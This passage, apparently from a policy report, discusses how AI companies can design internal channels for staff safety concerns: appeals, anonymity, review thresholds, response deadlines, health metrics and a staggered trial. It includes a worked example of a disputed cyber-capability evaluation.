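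A digest can also reveal who reported a concern. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting incidents that involve AI agents, suggests replacing narrative text with categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. In a staff digest, an entry such as "three concerns about cybersecurity tests, one of which led to a rerun" protects people better than a description of the flaw. But a sceptical researcher can't check an entry that vague. The company could ask each reporter to approve a more detailed version before it goes out.

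The NRC also considers formal recognition for people whose dissent makes a valuable contribution. A company could thank reporters by name, with their permission, and include some whose concerns it rejected. Otherwise staff might conclude that the company values only reports that turn out to be right.

### Thresholds that force a review

Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on which events, such as a serious incident or a failed safety control, should trigger a new outside assessment. They don't say what would make a concern serious enough to escalate. A company could extend the idea by requiring a review when a forecast passes a set threshold or when enough people raise the same concern. This extension is an inference, and no study shows that it keeps people reporting. A forecast should trigger a written answer rather than a fixed decision, for the same reasons as in a corporate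 prediction market.

The company needs to set the number of concerns carefully. Suppose 30 people know an evaluation well, and each has a 5 percent chance of objecting if it is sound and a 20 percent chance if it is flawed.

| Objections that force a review | Sound evaluations reviewed needlessly | Flawed evaluations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 96% |
| 5 | 2% | 74% |

These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who sit together often share opinions, and a few friends could easily arrange three objections. A low threshold still seems better where a review takes a day and a flawed evaluation could lead to the release of a dangerous model. The rule should only add reviews, so that one person with a good argument still gets an answer without having to find two allies.

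### Appeals

An appeal protects the reporter against an owner who is biased or wrong. AIWI wants companies' whistleblowing policies to set out an appeal process, and Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved findings to go to the board or a similar body. Ganz and Koch want the board to govern the anonymous channel itself. There is little evidence that appeals keep staff reporting. Nuclear regulatory staff have long been able to appeal, but many dissenters still doubted that the process led to good decisions.

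Directors seldom have the time or knowledge to judge a technical evaluation, but outside evaluators with employee-like access often do. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may tell these evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management. They treat this as an information-handling problem, but it could also help a company that wants to hear about risks. An evaluator who decided appeals might later have to assess the results of those decisions, so it would be safer for the evaluator to advise and the board to decide.

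The channel also needs a rule for contractors. The NRC lets contractors file a differing professional opinion but not appeal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protecting contractors may improve accountability but could require extra channels.

### Separate routes for wrongdoing and disagreement

The argument for separate routes is that the two kinds of report need different answers, and that the State Department and the NRC have long used such routes. It is not based on any trial.

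A reporter may not know whether she has found a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on catastrophic risks, as an AI safety concern, but lists intentional violations of AI policies as misconduct. A researcher who finds that a team skipped a required test can't tell whether the team did so on purpose. A dispute can also turn into misconduct if someone pressures staff to suppress safety concerns, which Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, lists as a separate category.

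A company would therefore do better to collect all reports in one place and handle them by two routes. The recipient would choose the route, tell the reporter which one, and split the case if it contained both kinds of problem.

### Anonymity and personal replies

Two-way anonymous messaging works well for questions such as "Which log file did you mean?", and OpenAI and Anthropic both have tools for it. But the reporter has to keep logging in, and she can't join a meeting to discuss her argument.

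The details of a technical concern may also identify the person who raised it. If a report quotes a log that only four people have read, leaving out the reporter's name does little to hide who they are, and each follow-up question makes them easier to identify. The NRC handles anonymous concerns through its allegations programme, not as differing professional opinions. For differing professional opinions, it lets a manager or the programme manager stand in for the dissenter and receive the decision on their behalf. An AI company could similarly let staff choose a respected colleague to argue their case. The reporter would have to trust that colleague, who would have to resist pressure to reveal the reporter's name.

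Anonymous reporters could also use the same random code for each report. The company could then see whether people report again, without learning who they are. Some would prefer a new code each time, so reusing one should be optional.

### Security, lawyers and outcomes

A written refusal might later appear in court as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar problem for outside assessments, since documents such as board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer short, vague replies, which would do little to raise a reporter's p.

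Ganz and Koch want the internal channel to be independent of the legal team as well as executives. In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications with lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying technical facts. The owner could therefore write the technical reasons himself and keep legal advice in a separate document. The company would still take on some legal risk, although a record of careful consideration might also help its defence.

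Decisions about security risks are harder to explain because the real reason may be secret. For evaluators' public reports, Charnock and colleagues propose letting companies remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and having the evaluator say whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Similarly, inside the company, a reporter without clearance could pick a cleared colleague to read the full reasons and tell her whether they answer her point. This is an inference from their proposal, and it would fail if everyone with clearance worked on the project in question.

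### Too many reports and too little time

An easier channel attracts more reports than the recipient can answer. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends making near misses easy to report and setting up routines for using the reports to improve evaluations and guidance.

Language models may help a company sort reports by grouping similar ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes work by Mylius (2024) in which language models inferred possible causes from incident reports. A named person should still check and sign each reply, because an expert who suspects that no human has read her argument may not write another.

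Speed is a newer problem for dissent procedures. The NRC's target of 135 working days for a differing professional opinion would be too slow for a company that releases a model every few months. In March 2026 the agency cut that target to 11 to 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Objections to draft documents, which used to take 59 working days, now have a target of 11 to 15. The agency ranks each case by its importance for safety, checks whether it has already settled the same issue, and frees the people assigned to the case from their other work.

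Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 working days. Both concerned drafts, and two cases are too few to show whether faster reviews are as careful. The agency's top staff official says they will be, but the president and Congress have pushed him to speed up. The agency also handles only about ten cases a year, so it can give each one dedicated staff.

An AI company with hundreds of concerns would have to choose which to answer first. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommends scaling the response to the safety significance of each issue and finding ways to settle cases without escalation. But if the company uses a severity score to decide who gets a quick answer, reporters have a reason to exaggerate. The form could instead ask which decision the concern might change and when the company will make it, since the recipient can check both answers.

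### Acting only to look responsive

Once a company publishes how many concerns it has upheld, the owner may start to favor the ones that are easy to fix. He can approve new posters and warning labels, reject anything that would delay a launch, and still report a high total. At the railway site where C3RS failed, many of the fixes were posters and briefings.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that an organisation can install with predictable effects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes a gap between rules and practice at Meta. It rates the quality of the company's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

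Concessions can also be mistakes. If an owner delays a release to please staff who have misread a test, the delay wastes time the safety team needed for other work. As a safeguard, outside evaluators could read a random sample of concerns each quarter, including rejected ones, and judge whether each decision followed from the evidence. The company could also report in the digest, six months later, whether each fix had worked. Both suggestions are inferences, and they would make it harder to earn credit for a token response.

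### A doubtful evaluation ten days before release

Suppose a company has tested whether a new model can break into simulated computer networks. Its rule requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in eight or more of 40 tasks. The model succeeded in two. A researcher reads the logs and finds that 15 of the 38 failures happened because a tool crashed. If the tool had worked and the model had succeeded in six of those 15 tasks, it would have reached the threshold.

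She tells the head of the evaluation, who thinks the crashes don't matter. She can also ask for the evidence behind the release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. If the summary doesn't answer her question, she files a concern.

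| Day | What the company does | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends the concern to the owner, who picks a reviewer from outside the evaluation and launch teams | By evening, both names and a reply date of day 4 |
| 1 | The reviewer summarises her argument, and the owner blocks final approval of the release until he has replied | The summary, to correct |
| 2 to 3 | The reviewer checks the logs and, if necessary, reruns the 15 tasks | A short update |
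| 4 | The owner decides | A written decision with reasons |
| 6 | Accepts appeals until the end of the day | Help with writing one, if she wants it |
| 8 | The board committee decides any appeal, with an opinion from an outside evaluator | A written decision with reasons |
| 10 | Releases the model, unless a decision has delayed it | A copy of the digest entry |

The idea for the day 1 summary comes from the NRC, where the person coordinating a review can email the dissenter a summary of the issues for comment and agreement. This takes about an hour and keeps the reviewer from spending two days on the wrong question. The deadlines and the block on approval are inferences.

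In the first case, the researcher is right. The reviewer reruns the 15 tasks and the model succeeds at seven, which brings the total to nine. On day 4 the owner writes: "You were right that the crashes hid successes. The total is nine, which is over our limit, so I have delayed the release by five working days while we add safeguards." He names the engineer who will repair the test and asks the researcher to check the repair. The company also stops counting crashed runs as failures in its other evaluations. A month later, the owner tells her whether that change has worked.

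If the reruns had produced only three more successes, the total would have been five and the release could have gone ahead on time. Even then, the owner should record the concern as upheld, because the test was faulty. Otherwise staff would learn that a concern counts only if it stops a launch.

Now suppose the evaluation team had already repeated the 15 tasks and the model had succeeded in one of them, bringing its total to three successes. On day 4 the owner writes: "The crashes were real, but the team repeated those tasks last week. The results are in the linked file, and three successes is well below our limit. I am not delaying the release. You can appeal until the end of day 6."

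The researcher opens the file and sees that the team used an older version of the model. She appeals on day 5. The outside evaluator runs the 15 tasks on the current version, finds two successes, and advises the board committee that a total of four doesn't change the result. The committee rejects the appeal on day 8 and explains why. The company releases the model on day 10 and keeps her objection with the release records in case later evidence supports it. Her report also led the team to put repeated runs in the main results file, and the digest should mention this change even though the owner rejected her concern.

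If a release went ahead automatically when the owner missed his deadline, managers could defeat a concern by ignoring it. Stopping the release automatically would let anyone delay a launch by filing a concern the day before. As a compromise, the release could go ahead only if the chief executive approved it and signed a statement that the concern was still unanswered. An AI company could prevent many of these cases by inviting objections to an evaluation before running it, much as the NRC does with documents that are still in draft.

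### Measuring whether the channel is healthy

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, refers to anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and to internal channels that are "actively used" and lead to appropriate action. It doesn't explain how to achieve either. The four measures below are inferences from problems other reporting systems have had.

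| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-reporting rate | The share of first-time reporters who file again within a year | Some people find nothing else to report |
| Time to a reasoned reply | The median wait, including concerns still waiting | Empty replies stop the clock |
| Earlier warnings | The share of known incidents that someone had reported beforehand | Vague reports look prophetic afterwards |
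| Candour gap | The difference between anonymous and named answers to the same question | It disappears if nobody believes the survey is anonymous |

The repeat-reporting rate is most useful when the company calculates it separately for people whose concerns it upheld, rejected with reasons, or left unanswered. If people whose concerns were rejected report again nearly as often as those whose concerns were upheld, the explanations are probably working. But people with serious concerns may also be more persistent, so this comparison doesn't prove that the reply affected whether people reported again.

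A company can accidentally make its waiting times look too short by counting only the concerns it has answered. Suppose it answers nine of 20 concerns in five days each and leaves the other 11 unanswered after two months. The average wait for answered concerns is five days, but the median wait across all 20 is two months so far. A second person should also check that each reply addresses the reporter's argument before the company counts the concern as answered.

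To measure how often staff warned of an incident before it happened, someone has to match incidents with earlier reports. That person should use dated reports and count only those that named the system and the way it might fail. The numbers will be small, so the estimate will be imprecise. If staff had reported five of 12 incidents beforehand, the estimate would be 42 percent, with a confidence interval of about 15 to 72 percent. Using several years of data, or counting near misses as well as incidents, would narrow that range.

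To measure the candour gap, the company could randomly assign half its staff to answer by name and half to answer anonymously. If 85 percent of the named group say they would report a flaw in their director's project and only 65 percent of the anonymous group say the same, about a fifth of staff probably hide their reluctance when they answer by name. An outside body should run the anonymous half.

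None of these figures should affect the owner's bonus. He could improve all four without making anything safer, for example by encouraging trivial reports and answering them quickly.

### A staggered trial

A company could test whether feedback sustains reporting by introducing it to teams in a random order. This proposal is an inference from gaps in earlier studies. For example, 24 teams of 25 people could all start with the company's existing practice, in which reporters get an acknowledgement and later a notice that the review has finished. After three months, six teams chosen at random would also begin to receive written reasons. Another six would join every three months, so that all 24 teams would receive reasons in the last three months of a 15-month trial.

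Every team would eventually get the better system, which makes the trial easier to justify than one that excludes half the staff. The random order also protects the results against sudden events. If a scandal made everyone more willing to report in the autumn, analysts could still compare teams that were receiving reasons then with teams that weren't.

Reviewers would write reasons for every concern from the start and handle every team's reports in the same way, but only the teams already in the new system would receive the reasons. The trial could then separate the effect of the replies from that of any fixes, which the Kampala experiment could not do. The digest would have to wait until the trial was over, because staff in every team would read it.

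Withholding reasons is risky because a reporter might have spotted a mistake in them. The company should therefore give the reasons immediately to anyone who appeals, and exclude urgent hazards from the trial. Both exceptions, along with conversation between teams, would make the effect of feedback look smaller than it is.

The number of reports would be simplest to measure, but it is more important to measure whether people who have reported once do so again. Independent reviewers who don't know which teams were receiving reasons should also rate how specific each report is, and whether it criticises a decision by the reporter's own managers. If feedback produced more reports but fewer that criticised managers' decisions, staff might have learned what management likes to hear.

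Even 600 people might be too few. If each files about two reports a year and reports arrive independently, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent rise in the number of reports, but the average rise across all the Kampala reporters was closer to 20 percent. Several companies could improve the chance of detecting a rise that small by running the same trial and giving their anonymised results to one outside analyst. They should agree on the analysis beforehand and commit to publishing the results even if feedback makes no difference.
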